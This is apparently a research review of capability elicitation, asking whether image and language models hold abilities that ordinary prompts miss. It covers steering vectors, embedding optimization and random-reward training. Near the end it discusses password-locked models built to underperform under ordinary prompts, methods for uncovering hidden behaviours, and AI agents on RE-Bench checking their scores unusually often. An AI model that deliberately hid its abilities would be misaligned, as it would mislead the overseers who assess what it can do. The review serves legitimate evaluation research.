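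| Category | CLIP's embedding | Optimized embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Texture | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Shape | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The same U-Net therefore scored about twice as high on colour when only its text input changed. This is the closest large-scale counterpart to the circle result. But each embedding in this model has 77 positions with 768 numbers each, so the optimization could adjust about 59,000 numbers per prompt, nearly as many as the smallest set of trained numbers in Zhong and Andreas's experiments with random transformers.

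The score may also be too high for the optimized embeddings. Zarei and colleagues collected 210 pictures per prompt from three generators and trained on the 30 that the same kind of automatic judge scored highest. Any features this judge tends to overrate could therefore carry over into the results.

One of the three generators was Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model under test, so some of the good pictures may have come from that model with ordinary prompts. For those prompts, optimization would make success more frequent rather than produce something that prompting never could. Training only on prompts for which all 210 of the model's own attempts had failed would be an easy way to check this.

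### One correction for every prompt

Zarei and colleagues also trained a single linear projection, which applies the same correction to every prompt. In its better version, the new embedding of each word also depends on the words next to it. This is a stricter test because one projection can't store a separate solution for each scene, though training could still supply some of the ability. The scores before and after are:

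| Model | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.38 → 0.54 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| SDXL | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| PixArt-α | 0.39 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion v3 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.60 |

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the projection recovers 40% to just over 50% of the gain from optimizing each prompt separately. Human evaluators also saw an improvement, though a less dramatic one. They preferred the picture made with the projection in 52% of comparisons and the original in 35%, and rated the rest as equal.

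The gain almost vanishes in Stable Diffusion v3, the strongest model on the list. Its own text embeddings may already draw out most of what the image network can do, or a linear projection may be too simple to correct the remaining errors. Optimizing the embedding separately for each prompt, as with v1.4, would help distinguish these explanations, because a large gain would mean that the image network could still do better. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of their gap is weak evidence about current systems.

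Zarei and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside CLIP. For the prompt "a green bench and a red car", the word "car" received more information from "green" than from "red" in CLIP's last layer. About 66% of the colour prompts had errors of this kind in that layer. Correcting CLIP's attention by hand, without training on any pictures, raised the colour score by only 2.93%, a small fraction of what the projection achieved. Either this kind of error is a minor cause, as the researchers believe, or the larger gains depend partly on what the trained corrections learned from the pictures.

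### Blue bananas without any training

Some of these objections don't apply to *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024), because the method uses no pictures of the target and no training. It changes only the embeddings of the object words. To strengthen "blue" in "a blue banana", it embeds "blue banana" and "banana" separately, takes the difference between the two embeddings of the word "banana", and adds that difference to the word's embedding in the full prompt. If the prompt also mentions a yellow cup, it subtracts the corresponding difference for "yellow banana".

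Magnet's method is similar to the linear latent intervention for the circles, but its directions are cleaner because the subtraction removes most of what "blue banana" and "banana" have in common. Averaging the difference over five similar objects made it more reliable. Magnet uses a fixed formula to calculate its strengths from the embeddings, so nobody has to pick the best setting for each prompt.

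Zhuang and colleagues tested Magnet on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 240 prompts, each describing two coloured objects, and generated ten pictures per prompt. Magnet raised the human annotators' score for matching attributes to the right objects from 59.1 to 74.0. It raised their score for whether the objects appeared only from 65.8 to 68.6, so it mostly helps the model attach colours to objects it already draws.

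Reversing the signs of the two strengths also made the objects swap colours. This is a useful control, since an edit that merely disturbed the embedding wouldn't be expected to exchange the colours so neatly. The method sometimes produced blue bananas where the unaltered model drew yellow ones, but it still worked poorly on broccoli, which is apparently too strongly associated with green. Such failures are hard to interpret because the image network may be unable to draw broccoli in another colour, or the edit may be too weak.

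### Rare combinations in newer models

Later text-to-image models replaced the U-Net with a transformer that updates the text and image signals together. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) worked with two such models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*. They noticed that a base model could draw "a child riding a swing" but struggled with "a carrot riding a swing".

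Their basic intervention spreads the embeddings of the words in a prompt further apart before each block of the network. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average embedding from each word's embedding.
2. Rescale what remains and multiply it by a factor greater than 1.
3. Add the average back.

Unlike the circle interventions, this one treats all the words alike, so it can be useful even when a tester doesn't know which concept the model is missing.

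It can also make the results worse. Kang and colleagues ran the same prompt with 500 random seeds and measured whether the altered embeddings pointed more towards the prompt's meaning, which they defined as the difference between the prompt's embedding and that of an empty prompt. The embeddings did so for about three quarters of the seeds. For the rest, the picture often lacked the unusual part of the request, such as a "hand shaped" object. The final version of the method, ToRA, therefore stretches only the main directions and rotates one of the others towards the prompt's meaning.

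Kang and colleagues report that ToRA makes rare combinations appear more clearly in images, videos and edits to existing pictures. ToRA needs no further training and no pictures of the target, so it is better evidence of an existing ability than an embedding optimized on such pictures. It also extends the evidence beyond U-Net models. Their claim that the missing content was "always there" is harder to assess. The words "carrot" and "swing" are in the prompt, so it would be surprising if their embeddings contained no trace of them. The intervention's success suggests that the network could use this information, but assessing the claim also requires knowing how often an unaltered model would have drawn the same thing.

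### Changing the layout before it is visible

The timing of an intervention within a single generation also matters. Zarei and colleagues got most of the benefit of their projection by applying it only during roughly the first fifth of denoising, then returning to CLIP's original embedding.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this early stage in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, they matched these features to objects and used them to predict where each object in the prompt would appear in the image.

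Their predictions were partly right even at the first denoising step, when the model's guess at the finished picture showed nothing recognizable. The overlap between predicted and actual object areas, divided by the total area the two covered, was about 0.26, where a perfect prediction would score 1. This is rough, but it suggests that the layout starts to form before anyone can see it.

Tinaz and colleagues then tried to change the layout by strengthening an object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressing them elsewhere. Early in generation, this moved bees, books and dogs to the chosen quarter. From the middle stage onwards, the method no longer worked, although other edits could still change the style. Even the early edits had to be strong. They suspect that information bypasses the edited layer through other connections in the U-Net.

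This goes further than a linear probe, because changing the features also changed the picture. But it isn't evidence of a hidden capability in the sense used for the circles, because ordinary prompting hadn't failed. The prompts, such as "an apple in a basket", didn't specify the position. The stages are also stages in making one picture with fixed weights, so we can learn from them when an intervention has to act, but not when training produced the ability.

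### Rare is not the same as absent

The text-embedding studies support one part of the circle result fairly well, that an image network can often do more than its usual input gets it to do. They can't show whether the model learned to do this from other combinations or saw examples in training, because billions of web images may well include some blue bananas.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues came closest to checking the training data when they applied their steering method to Stable Diffusion v1.5. They looked at how often certain words occur in captions from a dataset that supplied much of the model's training material:

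| Request | Captions | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| A beaker | about 52,000 with "beaker" | often turns unrelated pictures into beakers |
| A person walking left | 431 with "walking left", over 3.45 million with "walking" | little change, and sometimes the person turns right |
| A rainbow in black and white | none given for the combination | sometimes a grey arc, sometimes no rainbow or no change |

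The model had trouble with beakers even though the captions mention them tens of thousands of times, so steering towards them seems to improve access to something the model learned directly rather than produce an unseen combination. Caption counts can't show whether the training images included people walking left, because a caption may not mention the direction. The steering vectors again came from pictures of the target, 200 for each request, some of them generated by Stable Diffusion itself.

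It is also unclear whether large models combine concepts the way small ones do. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) studies a possible mechanism in which each part of the picture depends only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request. Building this restriction into a small model improved its generalization, but the paper describes its experiments on SDXL as "meant only to be suggestive".

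None of the studies of large models compares interventions with ordinary prompts at successive points in training. A low score for the finished model could mean that ordinary prompting was still catching up, had stopped improving, or had once worked better. To find out which, a developer could train a text-to-image model without any pictures of a few chosen combinations and save checkpoints along the way. Running Magnet and the ordinary prompt on each checkpoint would show whether the edit starts to work first, without using any pictures of the missing combinations.

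## Do language models show a similar gap?

Language models show parts of the gap, but none of the experiments below reproduces the whole circle result. Language models are easier to follow through training than large image generators, because several groups have published checkpoints from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Some researchers have probed these checkpoints, and others have steered them or trained them further. Other studies start with a finished model and measure how much of the benefit of further training an intervention can produce without that training.

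### Reading answers from early checkpoints

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Billa counted a task as acquired once a model got at least half the answers right at three checkpoints in a row. For five of the six sizes, Billa also trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict the correct next token from the last layer's activations.

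At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the probes predicted 70% to 99% of the tokens correctly, on all eight tasks. The models themselves got no more than about half of the answers right, and sometimes none. But a model had to get the whole answer right, whereas the probe's score counts single tokens. The last column below is a rough calculation that treats errors on separate tokens as independent:

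| Task, smallest model | Model, whole answers | Probe, single tokens | Probe, estimated whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% | 35% |
| Sorting five numbers | 34% | 98% | 90% |
| One-digit times two-digit number | 44% | 76% | 44% for a three-digit answer |

The gap may therefore disappear for multiplication, though it remains large for copying and sorting. The problem is clearer in the parity task, where the answer is "ODD" or "EVEN" and the models spell it letter by letter. If Billa scored every letter, a probe that guessed the first letter at random and then completed the word would get six out of seven letters right, or 86%. The actual probe got 87% in the smallest model.

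Billa also warns that the probe may be computing part of the answer itself. The probe trains on correct answers, and it scored highly at comparing two numbers even when the network still had its random starting weights. Billa therefore concludes only that the activations contain information about the answer, not that the model can use it.

In the same study, Billa also recorded the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, which is more informative because it needs no probe. The logarithm of this probability got halfway from its initial to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. At that halfway point, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. This looks like a response that grows while the output is still wrong, as in the gradual account of the circle models. But some of the early rise could come from learning easier things, such as that the answer to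 a sum contains digits.

Billa's main finding is that the number of dimensions the activations effectively occupy collapses early in training and then recovers, and that for the hard tasks this always happened before the model learned the task. That order is partly to be expected, because the collapse comes within about the first 1,000 steps on every task and the hard tasks usually take several thousand to learn. The same collapse appeared in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. It occurred even in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that never got more than 28% of a set of logic puzzles right, so the collapse evidently doesn't show that a model will go on to acquire a capability.

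### Anger before steerable anger

Steering vectors are closer to the circle interventions, since they change what the model produces. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested when such vectors start to work during the pretraining of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained each checkpoint briefly on dialogue, because the raw checkpoints mostly gave meaningless replies. To find a direction for anger, they used pairs of short scenarios, one that would make a person angry and one that would evoke another emotion. They took the main direction in which the model's activations differed between the two and added it to the activations in the top ten layers. ChatGPT then rated how angry the replies were.

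Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. By then, the model could already express anger when prompted. This is the reverse of the circle result, where interventions worked before prompts did. Steering towards fear also began to work fairly early, while steering towards sadness, surprise or disgust began to work later and had weaker effects. On multiple-choice questions, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones.

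She and colleagues suggest that for steering to work, a concept must be present and its activations must also be linearly separable from others. A simpler explanation is that the early directions were mostly noise or the steering strength was wrong, since they computed a new direction at every checkpoint but used one strength throughout. Park and colleagues, by contrast, tried sixteen pairs of strengths on each circle model. Under either explanation, the model had an ability that this intervention couldn't draw out, so failed steering at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

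### Rewarding answers at random

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested checkpoints by training them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, and their main task was computer-generated arithmetic word problems. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps, rewarding correct answers in some runs and rewarding answers at random in others.

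They describe three stages:

- **Dormant.** After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither kind of reward helped much. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points with true rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- **Receptive.** At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, true rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points. Random rewards added only 4.3.
- **Autodidactic.** Five billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text, random rewards alone raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

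The receptive checkpoint looks most like a model with a hidden capability, since it fails almost every problem but solves most of them after brief training. However, that training uses true rewards, which indicate which answers are correct, and it changes the model's weights. Under Balasubramanian and colleagues' definition, an ability that a model needs training to acquire is absent rather than latent.

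Random rewards avoid the first problem. Mao and colleagues prove that these rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model and the text of the problems. But the improvement was erratic. Four of the eight runs at the autodidactic checkpoint produced most of the improvement, ending at 59.0% to 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The researchers often report the best run at each checkpoint, but choosing that run requires the correct answers, so the averages are the fairer measure.

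A further experiment shows that the starting checkpoint matters. The researchers trained a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training on exactly the same sets of answers, with the same random rewards:

| Source of the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
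| Early mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets, so the difference can't come from the quality of the answers alone. Checkpoints with the same ordinary accuracy can also differ in this way. Two that both solved 3.5% of the problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards.

It is less clear what the models gain from random rewards. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training on meaningless questions can't teach arithmetic, so the model probably learned to make better use of arithmetic it already knew. Mao and colleagues accept that it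 may only have learned a better way to generate answers. That would still fit the idea of a hidden capability. But a prompt with a few worked examples might have the same effect, and then the ability would not have been hidden from prompts.

### Steering a base model with a reasoning model

A base model is one that has had only pretraining. Developers turn some base models into reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to get the improvement without changing the base model's weights. They ran the two models side by side, in what they call a hybrid model:

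1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token.
2. If they disagree, a small sparse autoencoder sorts the reasoning model's activations into one of 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
3. The hybrid adds the steering vector for that category to the base model's activations, and a small network sets the strength.
4. The base model produces the token under this steering.

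The researchers had trained these vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token where the two disagreed. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed on three sets of maths problems.

The result depended on how the reasoning model was trained. The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap on average with four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by distillation, or imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. That figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The published results for the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

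One base model, Qwen2.5-32B, appears in both groups, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

| Test | Base model | Steered with reinforcement-trained model | Steered with distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 78.4% |
| MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| Hendrycks-MATH sample | 65.7% | 80.6% | 69.7% |

The two reasoning models score similarly on their own, at 96% to 98%. The distilled model also steered about twice as many tokens, so too little steering doesn't explain its smaller effect. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge their method may just be worse at finding vectors for distilled models.

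The controls support the claim that the chosen directions matter. In two of the reinforcement-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and steering with random directions of the same length made the base model worse than no steering.

But the hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which decides where the base model should change course. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the hybrid can't pass on answers token by token, because it steers only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in these pairs. However, each choice among 15 vectors can supply up to 3.9 bits, so steering a tenth of the tokens in a 400-token solution could supply over 150 bits, far more than it takes to specify a numerical answer. The vectors probably don't encode answers in this way. Still, the method is closer to transplanting the circle model's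 embedding module than to overprompting, since an essential part comes from a model with more training.

### A direction that the base model doesn't act on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a case in which steering a base model failed. They studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, by comparing the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it by distillation.

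The researchers ran both models on the same written reasoning and recorded their activations. For each model, they calculated a steering vector by subtracting the overall average activation from the average shortly before backtracking. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

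The base model already contained a direction related to backtracking, but the direction didn't make it backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that training repurposed the direction. Finding a representation therefore doesn't always mean finding a capability. If they had tested the base model's vector only in the reasoning model, they could easily have concluded that the base model was already able to backtrack.

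The result covers one pair of models, and the researchers measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", so they might have missed a base model changing its approach without using either. Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy instead, and their hybrid also recovered almost nothing for this pair. Distillation may explain both results, but nobody has yet repeated Ward and colleagues' test on a pair trained with reinforcement learning.

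### Steering against a good prompt

None of these comparisons shows whether a better prompt would have been enough. Gupta and Gupta (2026) included a better prompt in their comparison in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They gave a model short texts that contradicted facts it had memorized, and recorded whether it answered from the text. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, made the model follow the text more often.

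Before this training, they took the starting model's activations on questions where it followed the text and subtracted those where it relied on memory. They added the resulting direction to the starting model at several strengths. On the same 137 questions, the models followed the text at these rates:

| Model and intervention | Followed the text |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% |
| Random directions of the same length | 45.3% |
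| Prompt designed to make the model rely on the text | 55.5% |
| Steering, strongest setting to pass the side-effect checks | 56.9% |
| Steering, most effective setting | 58.4% |
| Preference training | 75.9% |

The most effective setting recovered 40.0% of the gain from preference training, but it disturbed the model's predictions beyond the researchers' limit. The weaker setting recovered 35.0%, and the prompt recovered about 30% by the same calculation. The weaker setting and the prompt differ by two answers out of 137.

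Steering clearly did more than a random push. At the weaker setting, it changed the outcome on about 10% of the questions, always as intended. Gupta and Gupta also subtracted the starting model's direction from the trained model, which then followed the text much less often. Part of that drop came from replies that clearly gave neither answer, so a return to memorized facts doesn't explain all of it. The direction hardly changed during preference training even though the model's behaviour changed a lot, which supports their view that training mostly strengthened something already there.

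This doesn't mean the ability was hidden, though. The starting model already followed the text on almost half of the questions, and a well-chosen prompt improved its performance about as much as steering did. The model had also already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the direction formed during pretraining.

### Do the abilities arrive at random times?

Chance had little effect on when the circle interventions began to work, and mostly affected ordinary prompts. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more runs, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size.

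They tested simple abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely next token. This checkpoint varied widely between seeds, though larger models reached it earlier on average. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned to repeat the sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. Billa found milder variation across three seeds, which typically learned the hard tasks 300 to 3,600 steps apart.

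These results don't directly contradict the circle study, because they concern performance on ordinary prompts, which was unpredictable there too. An intervention by Baherwani and colleagues is a better comparison. In a transformer, attention heads determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The researchers copied the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it, leaving the rest of that earlier model unchanged. Patching up to 16 heads recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability. The ability therefore appeared one checkpoint early, usually 1,000 steps in a training run of 143,000.

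Like the transplanted embedding module, the attention pattern came from later in training. It was also most of the solution to the copying task, since it specifies which earlier token to copy. The experiment shows that the earlier model could use a good pattern, but not that it could have produced one.

The new attention patterns appeared at about the same time as the successful behaviour, so they must also have appeared at different times in different runs. In the circle models, by contrast, the turn came at a consistent step. But patching might also have worked much earlier than one checkpoint before success. If it started to work at the same step for every seed, the Pythia models would resemble the circle models. Patching the same patterns into checkpoints from 5,000 or 20,000 steps earlier would be a simple test.

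### How close are these results to the circles?

The match depends on the intervention, its timing, and whether the task was new to the model:

| Study | Intervention | Timing | Novelty of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | none, the probes only read | probes succeed before the model does | low, the tests resemble the training examples |
| She and colleagues | adds a direction | prompts work before steering | low, emotions are common in text |
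| Mao and colleagues | changes the weights | potential appears before accuracy | new problems of a familiar kind |
| Venhoff and colleagues | steers with a reasoning model's help | finished models only | new problems of a familiar kind |
| Ward and colleagues | adds a direction, without success in the base model | finished models only | unknown |
| Gupta and Gupta | adds a direction | works before preference training | low, the model already succeeds on nearly half |
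| Baherwani and colleagues | inserts later attention patterns | works one checkpoint early | low, repetition is common in text |

In all of these studies, the evidence is weakest on whether the tasks were new to the models. Even in Billa's experiments, where the training data are fully known, the tasks were not new. By the time the smallest model could multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers, it had trained on about 18,000 such problems. Only about 900 different ones exist, so it had seen each roughly 20 times.

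Billa's setup would be easy to adapt to test for this gap. One could train a model to copy three digits, copy five digits and reverse three digits, but not to reverse five. These tasks combine operation and length, just as the circle tasks combine colour and size. One could then use the three-digit examples to calculate a direction from "copy" to "reverse", which would correspond to the blue direction. If adding it made the model reverse five digits thousands of training steps before the ordinary prompt did, language models would show the same kind of gap as the circle models.

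## What does the gap mean for testing larger systems?

Park and colleagues hypothesize that prompts can hide how competent a generative model is. Even if that is wrong in general, the circle experiment shows that a model that fails under ordinary prompts may still have the ability, because overprompting succeeded in several runs where ordinary prompting kept failing. We can't infer from these runs how often larger systems have abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are simple, that real ones are often hierarchical or relational, and that most of their evidence comes from synthetic pictures.

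The circle study gives little support for the much stronger claim that latent interventions would expose important abilities in large systems, because its conditions were unusually good for elicitation.

### What the circle test had going for it

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether a language model can do several days of research. The model has to find out why a training method fails, run experiments and write up a result that specialists accept. It fails when prompted, and the developer considers testing it in the way Park and colleagues tested the circle models:

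| What the tester needs | Small blue circle | Research task |
|---|---|---|
| A known target | a small circle that counts as blue | a sound result that nobody can specify in advance |
| A direction for what is missing | the embedding of a vivid blue | unclear, since nobody knows which skill is missing |
| Cheap attempts | 100 denoising steps on a tiny picture | perhaps hours of computing |
| A reliable check | a classifier that made no mistakes on drawn pictures | specialists, who may disagree |

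The worst problem is probably finding a direction to steer along. Park and colleagues could embed a vivid blue because the model had trained on large blue circles. A steering vector for a language model usually requires examples of the behaviour, and if no model has completed the research task, there are no successful attempts to use as examples. The developer could use research papers written by people, but the resulting direction might capture the style of a paper more than the skill of doing the research.

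The search also grows quickly. If research depended on ten skills, each with a known direction, and the model needed help with two of them, there would be 45 possible pairs. Testing each pair at the sixteen combinations of strengths from the circle study would require 720 settings. Ten attempts at each setting, at an hour per attempt, would take 7,200 hours of computing. If the graders wrongly accepted 1% of failed attempts, they would also report about 72 false successes.

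Testing the parts separately is easier, because some of them have clear checks, such as whether a program runs. But success on the parts doesn't guarantee success on the whole. A model that gets each of thirty steps right 95% of the time will complete all thirty only about 21% of the time, if the errors are independent. Such a model may lack reliability rather than any particular skill, and reliability may not correspond to any single direction.

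### Changing the format

Software repair lies somewhere between the circles and open-ended research. The tasks take many steps, but automated tests can check the result. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests base models on such tasks. A model has to read a bug report, look through the project's files, edit the code and run tests. The software that carries out its commands is normally designed for models that have had post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions.

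Qin and colleagues changed how the software presented the task, without changing the model's weights. They wrote the commands and results as a document in a mix of Markdown and XML, two common text formats, and let the model continue it. They began each document with the first three steps of another model's attempt. They gave the model one short hint if it submitted its work without editing anything or kept repeating a command.

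They tested the format and the opening steps on 100 problems. The figures are success rates for a single attempt:

| Change | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From JSON, a stricter format, to Markdown with XML | 4.3% → 33.0% | 14.7% → 42.0% |
| From no opening steps to three | 24.0% → 33.0% | 28.0% → 42.0% |

A tester who used only JSON would have put the Qwen model's success rate at about an eighth of what the same weights achieved in another format. This is good evidence that prompts can hide much of what a large model can do. However, a better input was enough to reveal the capability, so the result doesn't support the claim about latent interventions.

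The other model's opening steps might supply the ability rather than reveal it. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because longer openings began to include parts of the solution. Even three steps can point the model towards the relevant files, so some of the improvement may come from the other model's work.

They also tracked a model of their own through pretraining. At the end of the second stage, 97% of its commands were valid but it solved only 10.2% of the problems, so the low score was mostly not a formatting problem. The third stage added records of agents at work and longer texts, and the success rate rose to 27.3%. In Park and colleagues' two-phase account, a model gains an ability before it connects that ability to ordinary inputs. Here the model learned to use the interface before it got much better at the task, though writing valid commands is only a small part of connecting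 a request to an ability.

### Trying again

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to look for an ability that a model shows only occasionally. Qin and colleagues ran each model eight times on each of 500 software problems. Qwen3-30B, an older model, succeeded in 7.4% of attempts. It solved 24.2% of the problems at least once, but none in all eight attempts. MiMo-V2.5 solved 59.4% of the problems at least once and 82 of the 500 in all eight attempts.

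If every problem had been equally hard for Qwen3-30B, eight attempts would have solved about 46% of them. The model solved far fewer, so its successes were concentrated on certain problems. Further attempts at the others would probably add less than one would expect from the average success rate.

If a model fails a problem in all eight attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures, and the limit applies only to the prompt and format the tester used. Sampling also requires a way to recognize success, which may not exist for a research task.

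### How well does fine-tuning recover a known ability?

To find out how well an elicitation method works, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built language models that did poorly under ordinary prompts but had abilities the researchers could measure separately. They then tried to recover these abilities by further training:

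| Training | What it recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of code or mathematics | most of the ability, often from a single example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | most of the ability, from a few hundred examples |
| Reference explanations of coding errors | part of it, well short of the known level |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model that was often wrong | often only part of it, however many examples |
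| Reinforcement learning from a reasonable starting level | most of it for code and explanations |
| Reinforcement learning from a very low starting level | slow progress, or none |

Fine-tuning also carried over between topics. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics were enough to recover performance in the others.

Reinforcement learning fails when the model rarely succeeds at the start, because it can only strengthen successes that occur. One of the methods generated 640 solutions per round and trained the model on the best 64. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts should produce about six successes per round, but one that succeeds once in 10,000 has only about a 6% chance of producing any.

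These recovery rates are probably optimistic for abilities that ordinary training leaves hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to be good at most of these tasks, which may have made the abilities easier to recover. When they trained small models from scratch to have a similar gap, recovery took two to four times as much data.

Good demonstrations of the research task may be hard to get, because a model may do better with a different approach from the one people would demonstrate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* cites RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. A model trained to work like a person might therefore do worse than it could.

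### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

If fine-tuning succeeds, a tester still has to work out whether the model already had the ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model has to learn from the training examples. Their quantity, excess description length, is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

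Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Both can be expressed in bits. The sum is the total amount by which the model's losses during training exceed $L_{\text{test}}$.

Suppose two models both end with a loss of 1 bit. The first model's losses on four examples are 6, 2, 1 and 1, so its total excess over that final loss is $5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6$ bits. The second model's loss falls evenly from 6 to 1 over 1,000 examples, so its excess averages 2.5 bits and totals about 2,500. The first pattern looks more like elicitation and the second more like teaching.

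*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. But needing little information doesn't prove the ability was already there, because some skills are simple enough to learn from very little. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model can improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format.

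Researchers can also limit how many of the model's weights may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gain took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The upper end of that range isn't far below the roughly 70,000 trained parameters that let a random transformer check parentheses, so researchers can't tell from the count alone whether training revealed an ability the model already had.

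A comparison with other models helps here. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) sets out such a test:

1. Train a random fraction of the model's parameters on the behaviour for 100 steps, and score the behaviour every ten steps.
2. Do the same with all the parameters, and divide the first score by the second.
3. Repeat the procedure on models of similar size that probably lack the behaviour, and with other behaviours.

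If the suspect model reaches 80% of its full score with a small fraction of its parameters and the control models reach only 20%, the training probably revealed something specific to the suspect model. If they all reach 80%, the behaviour is just easy to learn. Suitable control models are hard to find, because a developer can seldom be certain that another large model lacks the same ability.

### How reliable is steering?

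Steering vectors often fail. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered answers from three small language models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the concept and still coherently addressed the prompt. Only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method.

These averages include strengths that were much too low or too high, so they understate what careful tuning can do. But the right strength varies widely. For some concepts, a small increase in strength was enough to go from having no effect to making the text incoherent. With one method of computing vectors, two of the models needed strengths more than twenty times as large as the third did. A tester who reuses a strength from one model could easily conclude that another can't be steered.

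Fan and colleagues could partly predict the outcome of steering from the model's activations during the first six tokens, so finding a good strength takes much less computation. On concepts absent from its training data, the predictor scored around 0.7 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to success, too little steering and too much. However, it was trained on labelled successes and failures, and a research task that no model has completed would provide no successes to train on.

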